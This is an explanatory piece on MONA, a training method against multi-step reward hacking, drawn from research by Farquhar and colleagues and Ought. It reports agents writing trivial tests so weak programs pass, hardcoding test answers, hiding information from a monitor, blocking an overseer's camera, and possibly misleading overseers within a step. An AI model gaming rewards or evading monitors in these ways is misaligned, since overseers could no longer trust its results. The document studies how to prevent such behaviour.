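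Cursor, which works with attempts of hundreds of tool calls, uses a different method. When its model Composer calls a tool that does not exist, the developers insert a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and calculate what the model would have written with that hint. They then train the model to respond that way without the hint. This training applies only to that turn, while the final reward still covers the whole attempt. The method corrects one turn without adding a reward for the agent to collect, but someone has to identify the mistake and write the hint. Cursor used the method for many kinds of behaviour in Composer 2.5 but has not reported how much it contributed to the model's improvement.

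## Approving steps by foresight rather than by outcome

An agent that assigns credit accurately will also learn exploits faster. An early step that sets up a later exploit gets credit for the reward the exploit earns, even if the step looks harmless to everyone who checks it.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests, then a program, and earns reward for each test the program passes. It could write ten correct but very easy tests, then a program that handles only those cases. A reviewer who checks the tests one by one will find no mistakes. But the easy tests let the bad program earn full reward, so training on the total reward encourages both steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough by itself. In single-step reward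 hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward.

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) removes the agent's incentive to set up a later exploit. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, but that fails if nobody can tell that the agent is doing anything wrong.

### How the credit for a step changes

An overseer, which can be a person or a model, scores each step by how useful it predicts the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing how the attempt turns out. The training program then treats each step as a complete episode. This makes the optimisation myopic, or short-sighted, because later steps add nothing to a step's credit, but the approval is still non-myopic because the overseer considers the rest of the task when scoring.

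With r as the reward for the current step and r₁, r₂ and so on as the rewards for later ones, the agent learns to maximise the average of

ordinary reinforcement learning: r + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA: r + approval

| Part of a step's credit | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step itself | Included | Included |
| Rewards for later steps | Included, with discounting | Left out |
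| Estimate of what the step will lead to | From a critic that learns from later rewards | From an overseer that does not see later rewards |

Suppose the tests earn 0.09 points whether they are thorough or easy, and the program then earns 0.7 points on thorough tests or 1 on easy ones. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the agent with 0.79 points for writing thorough tests and 1.09 for easy ones. MONA gives 0.09 points in both cases, so the agent has no reason to switch to easy tests.

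Like MONA, ordinary training with a lambda of 0 credits a step with its reward plus an estimate of the future, but its estimate comes from a critic that learns from the rewards that follow. Once easy tests have led to high scores a few times, the critic gives them high values, and the agent learns to write them. MONA's overseer approves of easy tests only if it expects them to be useful.

### Why a value estimate is safe one step at a time

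Approval is a value estimate that the agent receives as a reward. Rewarding an agent with value estimates can make it stop at a promising state, as on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. MONA avoids this because the agent never adds up approval over time.

In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent that adds up the states' values stays at the means and never moves on to the end. An agent trained with MONA compares only its two possible next steps. It moves on because that leads to a state worth 99.03, while staying leads to one worth 97.06, and the 1-point penalty for being at the means is the same either way.

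Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval for an action is the average value of the next state under the best policy, then the reward plus the approval is Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. Choosing the action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal for the whole task, however long it is.

If the approval reflects an expert's policy instead of the best one, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. MONA can therefore outperform an agent that only imitates the expert.

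These proofs measure success by the task's own reward. If that reward is flawed, approval based on its exact optimal values would lead the agent to exploit the flaw. The overseer guards against this by approving only steps that make sense as part of an intended plan.

Wrong estimates can still make the agent linger. If the overseer overrated staying at the means by more than 1.97 points relative to moving on, the agent would stay, and it would face the same choice at every later step. But the error must be large enough to reverse the ranking of two actions, whereas adding up the values fails even when every value is exactly right.

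If every estimate of Q* is wrong by at most 0.05 points, the action the agent chooses is at most 0.1 points worse than the best one. But the agent can lose that much at every step, so the losses may add up over a long task.

A reader of the researchers' blog post about MONA asked whether the agent would learn actions that looked good to the overseer but did not work. One of the researchers replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve of clicking the menu link, but it could then see the mistake in the history and approve of going back. The researcher expected the agent to be inefficient but not useless. This assumes that the overseer recognises its mistakes, which is harder if they involve strategies it does not understand.

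Earlier research with human trainers also found that short-sighted learning had advantages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone observed that people tend to give too much positive reward, which can create "positive circuits" that an agent repeats instead of reaching the goal. Heavily discounting future reward was necessary in their tasks. Knox and Stone (2014) later found that agents could learn successfully from long-term human reward if the task continued after the agent reached the goal, so short-sighted training is not the only remedy for this problem. But letting a task continue would not stop an agent from learning to write easy tests for a later reward.

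### Easy tests in a coding task

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a coding task like the one described above. They had Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a simple Python problem and then write the program. Another copy of the model scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for passing them.

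The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Their dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with tests that the agent did not write. They trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's reward also counted towards the credit for writing the tests.

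The ordinary agents earned more reward but did worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, they typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, one agent wrote a test with a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later these agents settled on programs that returned a fixed value. The MONA agents kept improving, and their program for the sorting problem sorted the list.

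The ordinary agents' tests became narrower before the hacking was clear from the training curves. On one problem about capitalising words, an ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while a MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

The MONA agents had no direct incentive to write thorough tests either, because ten copies of a correct test could get a perfect score from the overseer. They probably wrote varied tests because the original model already tended to. The experiment shows that MONA removed the pressure towards easy tests, but not that it would have improved the tests of a model that wrote easy ones from the start.

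In a separate experiment with loan reviews, ordinary training taught a model to hide information from a monitor and use it later, while MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a 4-by-4 grid world. The agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

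The approval came from the value function of a policy that solved the task as intended. The researchers varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps ahead the agent considered, from 1 to the full 50. With a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, agents increasingly blocked the camera.

Random errors in the approval made agents fail more often at short horizons. Even with large errors, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

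They also trained neural networks with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. Ordinary PPO blocked the camera and collected both rewards in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. MONA never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. These rates confirm the published contrast but are not independent evidence, because Heath did not repeat the full training.

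In another test, MONA training started with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the task. MONA can therefore remove an exploit an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

The approval in the grid world was unusually helpful because it came from a complete solution to the task. The coding experiment is closer to real use, where an overseer may know little about the best way to proceed.

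### What approval may depend on

The overseer must not base its approval of a step on what actually happened afterward, because the approval could then credit the step with later reward. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model complete the task from each step and used the result as approval, multi-step reward hacking returned because the agent learned to steer the frozen model.

This rules out many automatic ways to score steps. Math-Shepherd and VinePPO score a reasoning step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. These scores work well if the check on the answer is reliable, but a flawed check would introduce errors into them.

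An overseer can also use help such as the agent's explanation of its plan or months of research into the likely consequences. The researchers consider approval safest if the overseer asks how a step would help the overseer finish the task, but this is also the most restrictive option because the overseer must be able to complete the plan. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the step will be if the agent continues, since people can often judge a plan they could not have produced.

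Getting forecasts from someone more capable than the overseer is riskier. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice that a step sets up an exploit and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the step without understanding why it works.

### The earlier case for supervising process

MONA builds on an older proposal to judge AI systems by how they work instead of by their results. One of the MONA researchers traces the idea to Paul Christiano, who had proposed training agents on an overseer's approval. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organisation Ought, argued for this approach, called process-based supervision, in more detail.

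Ought gives the example of an AI system that advises a business. Developers could train it on profits, which rewards decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a person with enough time and tools to examine them. For long tasks, the second approach means breaking the work into short steps that each make sense on their own.

Ought offers two arguments for this approach. First, it can work where results are unavailable or arrive too late, as when forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Second, a system that does not learn from measured results has no incentive to game the measurement.

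Process reward models also judge separate steps, but ordinary training adds their scores to later rewards. This mattered in the coding experiment, where both groups of agents received a score for their tests, but only those that also received credit from the later program learned to make the tests trivial. One of the researchers therefore describes "don't propagate rewards backwards in time" as a separate choice from judging the process, and as the main focus of the MONA paper.

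Ought also explained why developers might not adopt its approach. A system trained on final results can almost always score better on a chosen measure, and such systems had replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. Developers who break a task into understandable parts may therefore later feel pressure to train all the parts together on the final result.

### What the agent gives up

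MONA has the same disadvantage by design. It does not maximise the total reward, so an agent trained with it will usually score lower on that reward. The agent can also miss good plans that the overseer does not foresee. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. TD-Gammon might likewise have failed to learn its alternative to slotting if backgammon experts had been its overseers.

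An agent could win the overseer's approval for an unfamiliar plan by explaining it, but it would then have an incentive to make bad plans sound convincing too. The researchers prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. It may still flatter or mislead the overseer within that step.

Single-step reward hacking also appeared in the coding task, where some programs contained a list of the test cases and their expected answers. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did nothing to prevent it. MONA also would not have stopped the maths model from earning a perfect score with a single empty sentence, because that exploit needed only one reply.

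Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, argue that reducing multi-step hacking to single-step hacking is still progress. A single step gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation, and designers can limit how much any one step can do. Step length therefore matters, because an agent could fit an entire exploit into a long step, while a short step may force the overseer to predict more of what comes later.

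One of the researchers suggested that a step for an agent that uses a computer could include about 100 clicks or similar actions. The overseer could also see the immediate result, which would prevent many simple mistakes. In a version of the grid world where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe when the exploit took more work. Designers of real systems will not know how long the shortest exploit is, so the researchers advise them to choose the horizon conservatively.

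Even the right step length does not guarantee safe behavior. The first step of an exploit may look useful for an unrelated reason, and the agent may find the rest by accident. An agent could also plan toward goals of its own, even though training does not reward it for doing so. A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. In one small example, an agent that looked one step ahead earned 91 points, while one that looked two steps ahead lost 91.

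The researchers intended MONA for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate reliably. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking in those. A reader asked why anyone would train an agent this way instead of having the overseer choose the actions. One of the researchers replied that performance rose during training, which suggests that the agent learned something the overseer could not simply have supplied. This evidence is weaker in the coding task, where the researchers had told the agent, but not the overseer, to perform badly.

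### Approval from a trained model

People could not score every step of a large training run, so developers would probably have to train a model to do much of the scoring. Heath tested this in the camera grid world with two simple classifiers, one predicting the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original PPO experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack its reward. With more training, it might learn the task or learn to block the camera.

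Heath's second classifier also had to recognise the exploit, although MONA is attractive mainly because an overseer doesn't need to. A more realistic test would train the approval model only on people's judgments of which steps seem useful, then train the agent long enough to find that model's mistakes.
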